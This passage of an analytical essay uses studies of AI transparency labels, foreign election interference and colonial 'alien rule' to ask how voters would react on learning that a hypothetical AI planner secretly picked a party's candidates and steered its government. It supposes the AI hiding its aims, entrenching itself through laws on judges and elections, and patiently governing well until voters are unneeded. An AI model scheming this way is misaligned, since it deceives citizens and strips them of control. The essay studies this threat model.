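In a newer experiment, telling people what the AI was trying to do had a much larger effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

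| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone had no measurable effect, probably because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions halved the AI's persuasive effect. They also led people to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties for it.

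Anger was low, however, averaging between 1.7 and 1.9 on a 7-point scale in all three groups, and the instructions did not raise it significantly. People who read the instructions became warier, but they still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position. The same team found no sign that showing the instructions affected anger or counterarguing differently among people who already favoured the policy. This is mildly encouraging evidence that people from different parties could reach a shared judgement, although favouring a policy is a weaker attachment than having voted for a government.

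The experiment suggests that the wording of the newspaper's story about Harbour would matter a great deal. "An AI was behind Harbour" is like the label, and would probably do less damage than a page from the records in which the planner sets out its aim and tells staff to keep it secret, which is like the instructions. If the records show what the system did but leave its aim unclear, voters may get little more than the label.

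But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not include a human campaigner with the same secret instructions. People might have reacted just as badly to a person ordered to manipulate them. The result is therefore evidence that people dislike concealed purposes, but it doesn't show an identity effect.

Work on other kinds of message fits this pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter their users, with 2,610 people. A basic notice that they were using an AI changed nothing. Notices that described the flattery lowered trust slightly but did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

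People do care about authorship when researchers ask them to compare sources. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked comments by humans above comments by humans with AI help, and both above AI-written comments, with or without human review. They ranked comments with no stated author last. A party that admitted to using an AI might therefore lose less support than one that hid it. Together with the label experiments, these rankings also suggest that people can prefer human authors and still be persuaded by an AI.

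### Testing Harbour directly

None of these experiments holds a political movement constant and changes only who is behind it. To measure the identity effect, researchers could tell different groups that Harbour's hidden planner was a billionaire, a foreign state or an AI, and ask whether the government should go. If 50 percent said yes for the billionaire and 60 percent for the AI, the experiment would need about 390 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between the foreign state and the AI could take far more people, about 9,500 per version if the figures were 58 and 60 percent, as in the earlier illustration.

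The choice of participants would matter as much as their number. A sample of the general public would include many people who would have disliked Harbour anyway, so the researchers would need to recruit supporters of a real party and ask them to imagine that it was the one exposed. They should also ask each participant how many of the party's other voters she expected to turn against it. Her answer would be an estimate of r, which the experiments on blame and solidarity did not measure.

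## What happens when a foreign hand behind a candidate is exposed

Researchers have run something close to the foreign-state version of that experiment, and Romania had a real case in 2024. A government that secretly backs a candidate in another country has a lot in common with Harbour's planner. It is an outsider working through local people, and the public usually finds out late, from a leak or an intelligence report, when many people have already voted for the candidate. Those voters then have to decide whether the outsider's role matters more to them than their reasons for liking the candidate.

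### American reactions to an imagined election

In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, the political scientists Tomz and Weeks (2019) surveyed 2,948 American adults in March and April 2018. Everyone read about an imagined presidential election in 2024. In some versions, a foreign country (China, Turkey or Pakistan) stayed out of it. In others, the country endorsed a candidate, with or without a threat of consequences if that candidate lost, or ran an operation to help a candidate. Tomz and Weeks chose the country and the favoured candidate at random, and that candidate always won.

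Tomz and Weeks' *Online Appendix for "Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention"* gives the exact wording. The threat was that the country would rethink its economic and military ties with the United States. One of the operations was a gift of $50 million to a campaign. The comparison group read that there had been a false rumour of a foreign plan, so they too had an accusation in mind.

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval (points) | Total disapproving |
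|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | – | 5% |
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 | 40% |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 | 57% |
| Spread damaging but true information | 75 | 80% |
| Spread lies | 81 | 86% |
| Hacked voting machines | 85 | 90% |
| Gave money | 86 | 91% |

People condemned foreign money as widely as they condemned changing the vote count. Even when the foreign country only told the truth about a candidate, 80 percent disapproved. This gives the hopeful view some support, because it means an outsider's help can offend people even when it involves no falsehood. Harbour's planner also worked mostly by lawful means.

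The figure for endorsements is the most relevant to the identity effect. American newspapers, trade unions and film stars endorse candidates at every election, and it is hard to believe that 40 percent of the public would disapprove of that. Tomz and Weeks did not include a domestic endorser for comparison, so the difference can't be calculated, but much of the objection to a foreign endorsement is probably that the endorser is foreign.

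Roughly half as many voters turned against the foreign country when it helped their own side. Among Democrats, disapproval rose by 53 points when the country endorsed the Republican and by 26 when it endorsed the Democrat. For threats, the rises were 71 and 38 points. Republicans showed the same pattern with the parties reversed.

The double standard persisted even when the foreign country ran an operation, but if 90 percent of Americans disapproved of hacking voting machines, the parties can't have differed much about the worst acts. They disagreed much more about an outsider who had merely taken a side. That weakens the expectation that a country would unite over who was behind Harbour rather than over what it did.

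Tomz and Weeks also asked an easy question, whether people disapproved of how the foreign country had behaved. A Harbour voter could strongly disapprove of the planner and still vote for the nurse.

Exposure also damaged trust in elections, again on one side. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when the foreign country endorsed the Republican or threatened on his behalf, but barely changed when it did the same for the Democrat. This could weaken resistance, since people who no longer believe that elections work may see little point in voting against the winner. Harbour's opponents would be the ones losing faith in elections, their safest way to remove it.

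*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks, 2020) asked people whether they would support cutting diplomatic relations, imposing economic sanctions, threatening military force, or launching a military strike in response to foreign interference in an election. Respondents were more likely to want retaliation when the foreign power had sided with the party they opposed, but they rejected military responses even when their own party was the target. Tomz and Weeks conclude that interference can divide and weaken a country without provoking the demand for retaliation that an armed attack usually does.

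### When the candidate asks for the help

In the 2018 survey, the candidate simply benefited from what the foreign country did. Voters might be less forgiving of a candidate who had asked for the help. Tomz and Weeks tested this in a nationally representative survey in 2023, described in University at Buffalo's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*. People read about a presidential candidate who asked a foreign country for an endorsement, political advertisements, or an investigation of the opponent. Sometimes the candidate promised a favour in return, such as a trade deal.

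Even when there was no doubt about what the candidate had done, 73 percent of Democratic voters and 76 percent of Republican voters still preferred their own party's candidate. About a quarter did not, but some of them would have disliked the candidate anyway, so fewer than a quarter turned away because of the request. Even a full quarter would be close to the loss that Verasight's poll suggested for a campaign that had used AI.

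Supporters of the other party were not going to vote for the candidate anyway, so almost all of the punishment came from moderates and a minority of the candidate's own party. These voters thought the candidate less ethical, less competent and further from their own policy views. Similarly, some Harbour voters might decide after the exposure that the party had never really shared their aims, and that its good results, such as those on hospital queues, were a means to something else.

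Tomz and Weeks point out that a group this small can still decide a close election. In their experiments, a candidate lost less support for a request to an ally such as Canada or Britain than for one to China or Russia, and less for a request with no promise attached than for a bargain. So the size of the loss depended on details that a party would have every reason to dispute.

### Romania's annulled election

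Călin Georgescu, an agricultural scientist with far-right and pro-Russian views, ran for president of Romania as an independent in 2024. A month before the vote, he had 1 percent support in polls, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Romanian court annuls presidential vote after claims of Russian interference*. A week before the vote, he had about 5 percent, according to Całus (2025), in *Elections for the chosen few*, a commentary for a Polish research centre. On 24 November he finished first with 22.9 percent. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a pro-Western mayor, in a run-off on 8 December.

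On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified a set of intelligence reports. Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* summarises them. Someone had revived 797 old TikTok accounts to support Georgescu, and another 25,000 accounts had become active two weeks before the vote. One account had paid $381,000 to influencers who promoted him, although he said his campaign had cost nothing. The intelligence services suspected a "state actor" and a skilled marketing firm. They strongly hinted at Russia but did not directly accuse it of trying to swing the election.

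DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024) reports that TikTok denied finding any covert interference, though it had removed tens of thousands of fake accounts. The head of a Moldovan monitoring group told reporters that 600 Romanian-speaking Moldovans had worked on the TikTok operation from the outskirts of Moscow. On 5 December, thousands of people in Romania protested in freezing weather against Russian interference.

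The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, after validating the first round. Its reasons included the campaign's use of opaque digital technology and artificial intelligence. The judges meant AI as a tool used by people. Georgescu called the ruling a coup, and Lasconi, his opponent in the cancelled run-off, also condemned it. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who had come third in the first round, praised it.

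Georgescu then became more popular. In a poll by the Romanian firm IRES at the end of December, 62 percent of respondents called the annulment a bad decision, according to *Romanian Political Scene Reacts to Annulled, Rescheduled Presidential Election* (2025), published by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. Całus puts Georgescu's support in January and February at between 40 and 45 percent. MNI's investor note *CEE* reports a poll that gave him 50 percent but questions its reliability because a nationalist television channel commissioned it. In another poll, reported in Romania Insider's *Calin Georgescu heads poll for Romanian president*, he would have beaten Lasconi by 44 percent to 31.

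On 26 February 2025 prosecutors charged Călin Georgescu with several offences, including concealing how he had paid for his campaign. On 9 March the electoral bureau refused to let him stand again, and two days later the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. George Simion, a nationalist party leader who had come fourth in November, took his place. PISM's *Anti-Establishment Candidates Dominate First Round of Re-Run Presidential Election in Romania* (2025) gives Simion 41 percent in the first round of the new election on 4 May, up from 14 percent in 2024. He lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the independent mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 percent to 53.6.

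### The exposure and the annulment

We can't easily tell whether exposing a foreign hand made Georgescu more popular. The files came out on a Wednesday and the court annulled the election that Friday, so nearly every later poll measured the combined effect of the exposure and the annulment. The run-off on 8 December would have shown the effect of the exposure alone, but the court cancelled it.

Polls taken before the annulment don't show whether the exposure changed Georgescu's support. In the first days of December, AtlasIntel had him almost level with Lasconi in the run-off, at 47 percent to 44. Sociopol had him at 63 percent at about the same time. Most of these interviews took place before voters could have read about the files, and the two firms' results differed by more than any plausible effect of the exposure. IRES put him ahead by 48 to 29 later in December, but part of the apparent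 gain may have come from comparing different pollsters.

There are decent reasons to think the annulment caused most of the rise. PISM thinks voters saw the ruling as manipulating democracy, which made Georgescu a more credible opponent of the establishment. The analysts MNI cites attribute his gains to public anger at how the government handled the crisis. People could also believe everything in the files and still think the court was wrong. Lasconi had called Russia the biggest threat to national security, and she still objected to the ruling.

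The people who acted on the files were also badly placed to persuade Georgescu's voters. The governing parties' candidates had both failed to reach the run-off. According to PISM, 91 percent of Romanians distrusted Iohannis by February. The evidence was largely secret. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, warned that a court must not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. By late April 2025, Całus writes, the state had failed to show a credible link between Georgescu and the Kremlin.

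So Romania is weak evidence about how voters treat a proven outsider, because Georgescu's supporters could reasonably doubt that there was one. It is better evidence about what happens when the authorities punish a candidate before they have convinced his voters. If Harbour's opponents used the records to cancel its election, many people who disliked the planner might join its defenders, and the argument would be about the cancelled votes.

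The exposure doesn't seem to have broken up Georgescu's side. He and Simion together won about 37 percent in November, and Simion alone won 41 percent in May, though PISM had expected him to win only a fraction of Georgescu's voters. We can't tell how many people changed their minds in each direction, but a large, lasting loss of supporters would be hard to reconcile with those totals.

His opponents organised better the second time. The three governing parties had run separate candidates in November but agreed on one for May. Całus attributes this to Georgescu's surge and the wider rise of anti-establishment movements, so the files may have had little to do with it. The joint candidate missed the run-off, but voters who opposed Simion united behind Dan, and turnout rose from 53 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the second. The threat may have helped to unite Simion's opponents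 enough to win, though it did not divide his supporters. Harbour's opponents might also win without attracting many of its voters, if they united against it and the election was still fair.

### Calling a true exposure fake

When a politician keeps supporters by calling a true exposure fake, researchers call the benefit the liar's dividend. This benefit is larger when forgery is common, as is the benefit from false accusations in the coordination game.

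The nearest test is in the 2023 survey. In some versions, party leaders cast doubt on whether the candidate had asked for foreign help, and in others they defended the request. The opposing side then replied. The University at Buffalo reports that both tactics reduced the punishment compared with versions where nobody disputed or excused what had happened. Tomz and Weeks suggest that candidates could limit their losses by playing up uncertainty. Their figures of 73 and 76 percent loyalty come from versions that left no doubt about what had happened, which is stronger proof than real voters get.

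The experiment measured how much people gain by casting doubt, whether or not they are lying. The Romanian example is limited in the same way. Georgescu denied any relationship with Russia, and the authorities had not proved one, so nobody can confidently call his later support a liar's dividend. A denial like his carries little risk when the evidence is secret, because the public cannot check it.

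Harbour's records would be public, which helps, but they are text, and a determined forger can produce thousands of pages of it. The party could publish a second set that differed in a few places and say someone had tampered with the first. Suppose undisputed proof would cut its vote from 45 percent to 34, but half of the voters it would have lost believe the tampering story. It would then keep 39.5 percent. The extra 5.5 points are its liar's dividend, and in a country with several parties they could decide who governs.

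Physical evidence would help. Investigators could seize the computers that ran the planner, or the firm that owned the system could confirm the records even though doing so went against its interests. Nobody in Romania could offer equivalent evidence, because the alleged culprit was a foreign state that denied everything or said nothing. A company subject to the country's own courts is easier to question than an intelligence service in Moscow.

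### Where an AI differs from a foreign state

Voters have no old loyalties to an AI, whereas Russia already had some sympathisers in Romania. Georgescu had said in 2021 that Putin "loves his country", and he wanted to block aid to Ukraine. A voter who was tired of the war could take Russian support as a sign that Russia and Georgescu wanted the same thing. If an AI's aims are unknown, voters for the party it backs have less to agree with, and they might condemn it as readily as anyone else.

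But in the American experiments, people divided according to whose candidate had gained, even though China, Turkey and Pakistan have no obvious following in either party. So a lack of existing sympathy for the planner may not prevent a split over it. It helped Harbour win, and Harbour's voters would judge it as people whose side had benefited.

People also react less strongly to help from an ally. An AI has no alliances, but voters might judge it by who built it. They might react to a system built by a university in their own capital much as Americans reacted to help from Canada, and to one built by a rival power as they reacted to help from China. If so, people could be less alarmed to learn that the AI was built in their own country, although that would not make a misaligned AI any safer.

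One reason for the hopeful view is that switching off an AI doesn't risk a war, unless the system belongs to a foreign state. Americans rejected military action against a country that had interfered in their election, perhaps because everyone would suffer from it. A Harbour minister could even call for the planner to be switched off himself, have it shut down in front of the cameras, and stay in office with the judges law still in place.

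The outsiders in these cases also did much less than Harbour's planner, which chose the candidates and then directed a government for three years, while they only supported a candidate during a campaign. This should make the objection stronger, but voters would also have three years of results to weigh against it. Neither the Americans in the surveys nor the Romanians had such results to consider.

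If people split along party lines because only one side gained, the discovery most likely to unite them would be that the planner had helped both. Foreign states sometimes back rival parties too, but an AI that wanted influence under any government would have a strong reason to advise every serious party, and could do so with little extra effort. Once both sides were exposed, Harbour's voters could no longer dismiss the exposure as the opposition's trick, and the opposition could no longer use it to win an election. But if the Harbour records came out in March and the opposition's in September, the two sides would have spent six months defending and attacking the planner, and many people would not want to give up the positions they had taken.

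## Whether outsiders who govern well come to be accepted

The foreign states in Tomz and Weeks' surveys did not govern the respondents. Colonial powers and occupying armies have governed foreign populations, sometimes for decades, and a few built railways and kept the streets safe. They had local people working for them and results that anyone could see, both of which might protect Harbour's planner after its exposure. If good government can make people stop minding where a ruler comes from, the history of these places should show it.

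The sociologist Michael Hechter thinks that outsiders who govern well can come to be accepted, up to a point. In *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, Hechter (2013) studies alien rule, or government by people whom the governed regard as outsiders, which he finds wherever people from one cultural group run the affairs of another. He argues that such rulers can earn legitimacy, although most people assume their rule is illegitimate. People then obey them because they think they should, and not only because of the police.

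### Fair and effective rule

In a talk at Ohio State University, *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), Hechter named two conditions, effective government and fair government. Government is effective to the degree that citizens have a growing economy and plenty of public services that suit their culture. It is fair to the degree that rulers respect procedural justice, which concerns how they reach a decision, not who gains from it. A tax office that applies the same rules to everyone and listens to appeals can be fair in this sense even to people whose taxes go up.

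Harbour has done well on the first condition, good services. On the second, voters could already see that it had changed how the country appoints judges, and most put up with it. The records also show that nobody could have made a case to the real decision-maker, because nobody knew who it was. Hechter requires both conditions, so on his account shorter queues can't make up for that.

The theory also has to explain why some resentful populations revolt and others don't. *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (*Nations and Nationalism*, 2009) separates the demand for self-rule from the supply of people who will take part in resistance. Demand falls as outsiders govern more fairly and effectively. Supply grows when the outsiders strip native elites of their traditional authority and offer them little for collaborating. A village may dislike its foreign governor for years without resisting,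 because the headman has kept his position and his sons have jobs in the governor's office.

In the formula from the coordination game, fair and effective rule lowers a voter's q and raises her s. The supply side also depends on s, but only for the few people whom others would follow. Harbour's planner has given those on its side, the nurse and the mayors, offices they would not otherwise hold. But the broadcasters and judges who lost out are the elites whom Hechter would expect to lead a revolt, and a more careful planner might have found them comfortable jobs.

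Spanish peasants in 1808 seem to have rejected good terms because a foreigner offered them. In the *Introduction* (2014) to his book *Alien Rule*, Hechter writes that King Joseph offered Spaniards a constitution with an independent judiciary, a free press and an end to feudal privileges. Clerical landlords owned 3,148 towns and villages, and their tenants were among the poorest in Europe. The peasants nevertheless followed their priests and rose up against the constitution. Joseph was Napoleon's brother, and French troops had put him on the throne a month earlier. In Hechter's account, the peasants preferred poor rule by Spaniards to the promise of better rule by Frenchmen.

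Joseph's failure doesn't show that Harbour's voters would be equally unmoved, because a promise is much weaker than an operation that has already happened. The priests also stood to lose their privileges under the constitution, so their part in the rising fits the supply side of Hechter's theory about as well as it fits a dislike of foreigners.

### Taiwan and Korea under Japan

Japan took Taiwan in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and held both until 1945. *Resistance to Alien Rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2013), a chapter in Hechter's book, explains that the comparison is useful because the two countries had many features in common, but Koreans resisted a good deal more than the Taiwanese did. The 2009 article concludes that nationalist resistance was strongest in the earliest phase of occupation, and weaker where native elites had more opportunities and where government was fairer.

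Taiwan's history fits the conclusion about timing fairly well. Taipei Times (2018) reports that Japanese forces captured the last opposition stronghold in October 1895 and declared the island pacified, but uprisings continued for years. Governors changed quickly until Kodama Gentaro, who took over in 1898, stayed for eight years and built 10,000 kilometres of roads and railways. Taiwan Review puts the Taiwanese losses at about 7,000 soldiers and thousands of civilians. Thousands more died in the Tapani Incident of 1915, the last major revolt, although smaller outbreaks followed in remote areas.

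People can stop resisting without becoming content. Taiwan Today credits much of the calm to the colonial land survey. The Qing dynasty, which ruled Taiwan before Japan, had never settled who owned the land. The Japanese drew detailed maps of villages, rivers and mountains, listed who was entitled to live in each place, and held a census in 1905, years before the first one in Japan itself. Rebels could no longer hide, and both crime and resistance fell markedly. Japan's stronger army also helped.

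If Hechter is right that the Taiwanese settled down because Japan governed them better, then good results would protect Harbour's planner after its exposure. If they settled down because officials knew where everybody lived, the planner might need only the state's records, which it would be unusually good at reading. The roads, the fairer administration and the maps all arrived within a few years of one another, so we can't tell from Taiwan alone how much each contributed.

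Comparing Korea and Taiwan helps, but the two colonies differed in more than how Japan governed them. Korea had been a sovereign state for centuries, while Taiwan had been an isolated province of the Qing. The political scientist Christina Lai (2025), in *Norm contestation and framing strategies*, calls this the straightforward explanation for Korea's stronger demand for independence, although she doesn't think it can account for the arguments activists chose in each place. Lai also writes that Japan's policies in the two colonies were similar in the early years, but Hechter's argument depends on the policies having differed. Both could be right if similar policies left Korean elites, who had a state to lose, much worse off than Taiwanese elites.

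After the First World War, activists in both colonies took up President Woodrow Wilson's principle of national self-determination. Koreans declared independence in 1919 and demonstrated across the country in the March First Movement, which the Japanese authorities put down with mass casualties. From 1920 into the 1930s, Taiwanese elites petitioned the parliament in Tokyo for a local parliament of their own, which Tokyo did not grant. The same widely publicised idea led to a demand for independence in Korea and for better treatment in Taiwan, though Japan ruled both. News of Harbour's planner could divide people in much the same way, with some voters wanting it switched off and others wanting a committee to supervise it.

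Resistance also changed how Japan governed. Lai argues that the two movements, together with Tokyo's wish to look civilised at the Paris Peace Conference, pushed Japan towards a more conciliatory policy that officials called "cultural rule". If so, earlier protesters had won some of the fairness that later calmed people down. A comparison of fairness with resistance therefore can't easily separate the effect of fair government on resistance from the effect of resistance on government.

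The Taiwanese case partly supports the hopeful view. Speakers of two Chinese languages, Hoklo and Hakka, resisted the Japanese, and so did Aboriginal people. Taipei Times reports that many historians now trace a shared "Taiwanese" identity to Japanese oppression. An outsider in power can apparently give divided people something in common, as Jackson and colleagues' robot experiments suggested on a much smaller scale. But in Taiwan this took years of harsh treatment, while Harbour's voters have had three years of cheaper electricity.

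### Stepfamilies and famines

Hechter applies his theory to colonies and military occupations, but also to company mergers, universities that send an outsider to run a failing department, and stepfamilies. One published reply objected that the definition is too broad, and raised the rights of naturalised citizens in the United States, the accountability of colonial rulers, and the place of newer nations within the European Union. An elected mayor who was born abroad may count as culturally different from her voters, but it would be odd to explain her popularity and a colonial governor's with the same theory.

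The objection matters here because only a broad definition could include an AI. Hechter writes of rulers from "a different cultural group", and an AI arguably doesn't belong to any group. Yet an AI trained on a country's own newspapers and novels, and fluent in its slang, might seem less foreign than a Japanese governor did in Taiwan, even though it isn't human. Some voters would see it as a product of their own university, while others would find it more alien than any human ruler.

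Hechter, who proposed the theory, admits in the book's *Conclusion* (2014) that outsiders' record of governing has often been lamentable. Colonial powers wanted markets, labour and raw materials for use at home, and armies of occupation mostly serve the strategic and economic interests of the country that sent them. Rulers who don't intend to stay long have little reason to spend money on pleasing the population. He expects such regimes to fail to win legitimacy and to meet resistance sooner or later. His later essay, *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine* (2021), discusses two famines whose victims had reason to regard their governments as foreign.

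By the same reasoning, outsiders who plan to stay have good reason to govern well, at least while they need people's cooperation. A misaligned AI that expected to hold power for a century might therefore run hospitals well until it had enough robots to do without voters.

This affects how much a voter should learn from three good years. Suppose a voter has just read the records and thinks the planner is equally likely to mean well or mean harm. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a well-meaning planner would produce three good years 90 percent of the time. If a harmful planner would be a short-term exploiter, who produces them perhaps 20 percent of the time, good results should lower her estimate of harm from 50 percent to about 18 percent. If it would be a patient schemer, who produces them nearly as often as a well-meaning planner, say 80 percent of the time, her estimate should fall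 only to about 47 percent.

So the hospital queues are good evidence that a ruler is not a looter, but almost no evidence that an AI ruler is not just being patient. Voters may not see this, because most people judge a government by what it has done for them, which is a fairly sensible habit with human governments.

### Changing only where the ruler comes from

Historians can't separate the effect of a governor's foreignness from the effects of his soldiers and railways. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, including Hechter, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment designed to do this, with college students in the United States and Israel. The experiment varied whether a ruler was native or alien while keeping the ruler's other characteristics the same, then tested whether the power to punish could make up for any disadvantage an alien ruler had. The outcome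 was compliance, meaning how far people did what the ruler wanted.

Students complied less with alien rulers than with native ones. Being able to punish did not allow the alien rulers to catch up.

This is the same kind of comparison as the identity effect, but with a human outsider in place of Harbour's AI. The rulers differed only in who they were, so that caused the gap in compliance. This supports the claim that people object to outsiders as such. It also suggests that a ruler can't simply frighten people into treating it as one of their own, which would matter if Harbour's planner responded to exposure with more police.

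But people can comply less without revolting. They may pay late or do as little as they can get away with, and many governments survive that. The experiment also gave the alien rulers the power to punish, while the important question for Harbour is about rewards. Hechter's theory allows outsiders to start at a disadvantage and overcome it through years of fair and effective government. An alien ruler in a laboratory has no time to do that, and the power to punish is not a substitute for a record. So the result is compatible with the theory and leaves open whether Harbour's record would overcome its disadvantage as an outsider.

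### When the outsider is a machine

People who distrust a human outsider often suspect him of favouring his own side, and a machine may seem to have no side. Hechter's idea of fairness could even count in the machine's favour. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024, *Public Choice*) cites him in suggesting that algorithms might score higher on procedural fairness, because an algorithm sticks to its rules and has nothing to gain from bending them.

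They tested this in an online experiment with real money and pairs of strangers. Each player earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting the zeros in grids of numbers against the clock, and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. These tasks stood for luck, effort and talent. A decision maker then divided the pair's combined earnings between the two players, and each player could ask for the decision maker to be a person or an algorithm. The person was an anonymous third party with no stake in the result. The algorithm drew on decisions from an earlier group of people, and was more likely to move money in situations where that group had been more likely to do so. If the players asked for different decision makers, one was chosen at random.

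Some versions left room for bias, because the decision maker could see which painting each player had preferred and might favour someone of similar taste. More than 64 percent of players chose the algorithm across the versions, whether or not the human could have been biased, although Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to want it only when there was room for bias. So fear of bias doesn't explain the preference, and neither does caution about risk or the player's own view of what was fair. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they hoped that a person would respect their work.

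The players then rated the decisions they got. They were slightly more satisfied when a human had decided, whatever the decision was, even though the majority had asked for a machine to decide.

Players' satisfaction depended mostly on how much money they received and whether the split matched their own idea of fairness. But they were quite tolerant of splits that followed someone else's. An invented example shows how far reasonable ideas of fairness can differ. Anna earns 100 tokens by luck, 200 by effort and 100 by talent, while Ben earns only 100, all by effort, and every token is worth the same.

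| Principle | What players keep | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Everything they earned | 400 | 100 |
| Meritocratic | Earnings from effort and talent, with luck shared equally | 350 | 150 |
| Choice egalitarian | Earnings from effort, with luck and talent shared equally | 300 | 200 |
| Egalitarian | Nothing of their own, since everything is shared equally | 250 | 250 |

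Ben would like the bottom row best, but he can see the reasoning behind the top one. If the decision maker gave 100 tokens to Anna and 400 to Ben, that split would fit no principle in the table. Decisions that fitted no consistent principle caused the sharpest fall in satisfaction, and Chugunova and Luhan describe the reaction to them as very strong and negative.

This suggests that the judges law would be the part of the newspaper's story that hurt Harbour most. Voters might forgive a planner that put hospitals ahead of schools, since plenty of human governments do that for reasons anyone can follow. They would find it harder to forgive a law that made sense only as a way of keeping the planner in power. The judges law could look like a reform on the day it passed, but three years later, once people could read the plan it belonged to, it could look like an attempt to keep the planner in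 power.

The experiment involved only a few euros, and much more is at stake in government. The alternative to the algorithm was also an unknown stranger, whereas Harbour's voters would be comparing the planner with politicians they have known for years, some of whom they like and many of whom they don't. Still, the experiment weakens the idea that people recoil from any machine with authority over them. Chugunova and Luhan had expected more aversion because, in the earlier studies they summarised, people were willing to give machines analytical tasks but reluctant to give them social ones, and were particularly averse to algorithms in moral matters.

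Consumers in everyday situations are split almost evenly between human and algorithmic decision-makers. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes a survey that assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decider and asked whether they wanted to switch. They ended up with the algorithm 52.2 percent of the time. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, finds that cost, speed and accuracy strongly affect which one people prefer, so they seem willing to choose the machine when it is cheaper and more accurate.

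People also want some control, however, as well as good performance. Three experiments on finance and dating, with 1,192 participants in total, varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the benefits were high or low, and whether the user kept any control. The experiments gave little evidence that people are averse to algorithms by default. People accepted or rejected a decision according to the benefits they expected and their ability to exercise control.

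Voters control a government mainly through their power to vote it out. A Harbour voter who trusted the next election could reasonably enjoy the short queues and accept the planner provisionally. If she learned that the planner had designed the change to the electoral commission, she would have the benefits without the control. An opposition that wanted to persuade her might do better to talk about the commission than about the dangers of AI, which she may already have discounted.

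Harbour's ministers would dispute that she had lost anything, since people had signed every law. Chugunova and Luhan deliberately left out such mixed arrangements, in which software advises and a person decides, to get a clear picture of the two extremes. Harbour is formally a mixed case, and most people in Quinnipiac's poll preferred a mix for reading medical scans. But while a doctor who looks at a scan can overrule the software, ministers are much less likely to overrule an AI if they don't know they are taking its advice or if they owe it their careers.

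### Finding out after the benefits

All of the colonial evidence fits Harbour badly in one respect, because colonial subjects knew who ruled them. The people of Taiwan watched an army land, fought it and lost before they got the railways. Harbour's voters got the benefits first and will find out later who was in charge.

Hechter's finding that resistance is strongest early on is hard to apply here, because it isn't clear when "early" begins. If people accept a ruler because they have got used to its rule, Harbour's planner has already had three quiet years and the dangerous period may be over. If they resist early because the outsider is a shock, the dangerous period begins on the day the newspaper story comes out, though the planner would face it with a better record than any new colonial governor has had. Part of the early resistance in Taiwan was also a war against an invader, whereas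 Harbour hasn't killed anyone.

People may also see benefits differently once they learn who was behind them. A man who discovers that his closest friend at work was an undercover investigator doesn't deny that he enjoyed their lunches, but he no longer counts them as friendship. Some Harbour voters would come to see the hospital programme as bait, while others would value the operations as much as before. The colonial cases don't show how many would take each view, since nobody in Taiwan ever had to reconsider who had built the railway.

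The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) argues that legitimacy takes more than effective government, which suggests that the secrecy would count heavily. Her example is a native government, that of the United States. In her view it remained largely trustworthy by objective standards, but Russian interference had challenged its legitimacy by violating widely shared values about how elections should work. A planner that had secretly chosen a winning party's candidates would violate the same values, and providing good services such as hospitals could not make up for that.

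Secrecy also changes who could lead a revolt. Everybody in a village knew that a headman who worked for the Japanese had chosen to, so he would find it hard to lead them against the Japanese. The nurse never chose to work for the planner, so the morning after the exposure she could truthfully say that it had deceived her too, and become its most persuasive opponent. Hechter's theory gives reason to doubt that she would, because she has a ministry to lose and the opposition is unlikely to offer her another. Harbour's opponents could change this by promising posts to members of the party who break with the planner in the first week, though people who spent three years fighting them would find that hard to accept.

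The planner's defenders could respond by making its role public. In medieval Genoa, one of Hechter's cases, the leading families distrusted each other so much that the city hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a one-year term. Harbour's leader could apologise for the secrecy, point to the queues, and ask voters to keep the planner on as an official adviser, much as Albania openly gave an AI system a ministerial title in 2025. Some of the people who preferred an algorithm to a stranger might well agree. But the Genoese could send their podestà home when his term ended, while Harbour's voters could not be sure of removing the planner, because it would be counting the votes.

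## Cases in which an AI held or hid a part in politics

In September 2025 Albania's government openly gave an AI system a minister's title, something like the arrangement that Harbour's leader might offer after an apology. On the discussion site Reddit, researchers hid AI accounts among people who were debating politics and other subjects. Elsewhere people have campaigned on behalf of a chatbot they liked. None of these systems was seeking power for itself, so we can't tell from these cases how a country would treat one that was. They are better evidence about whom people blame when they object to an AI, and whether the objectors come from more than one side.

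### Albania's AI minister

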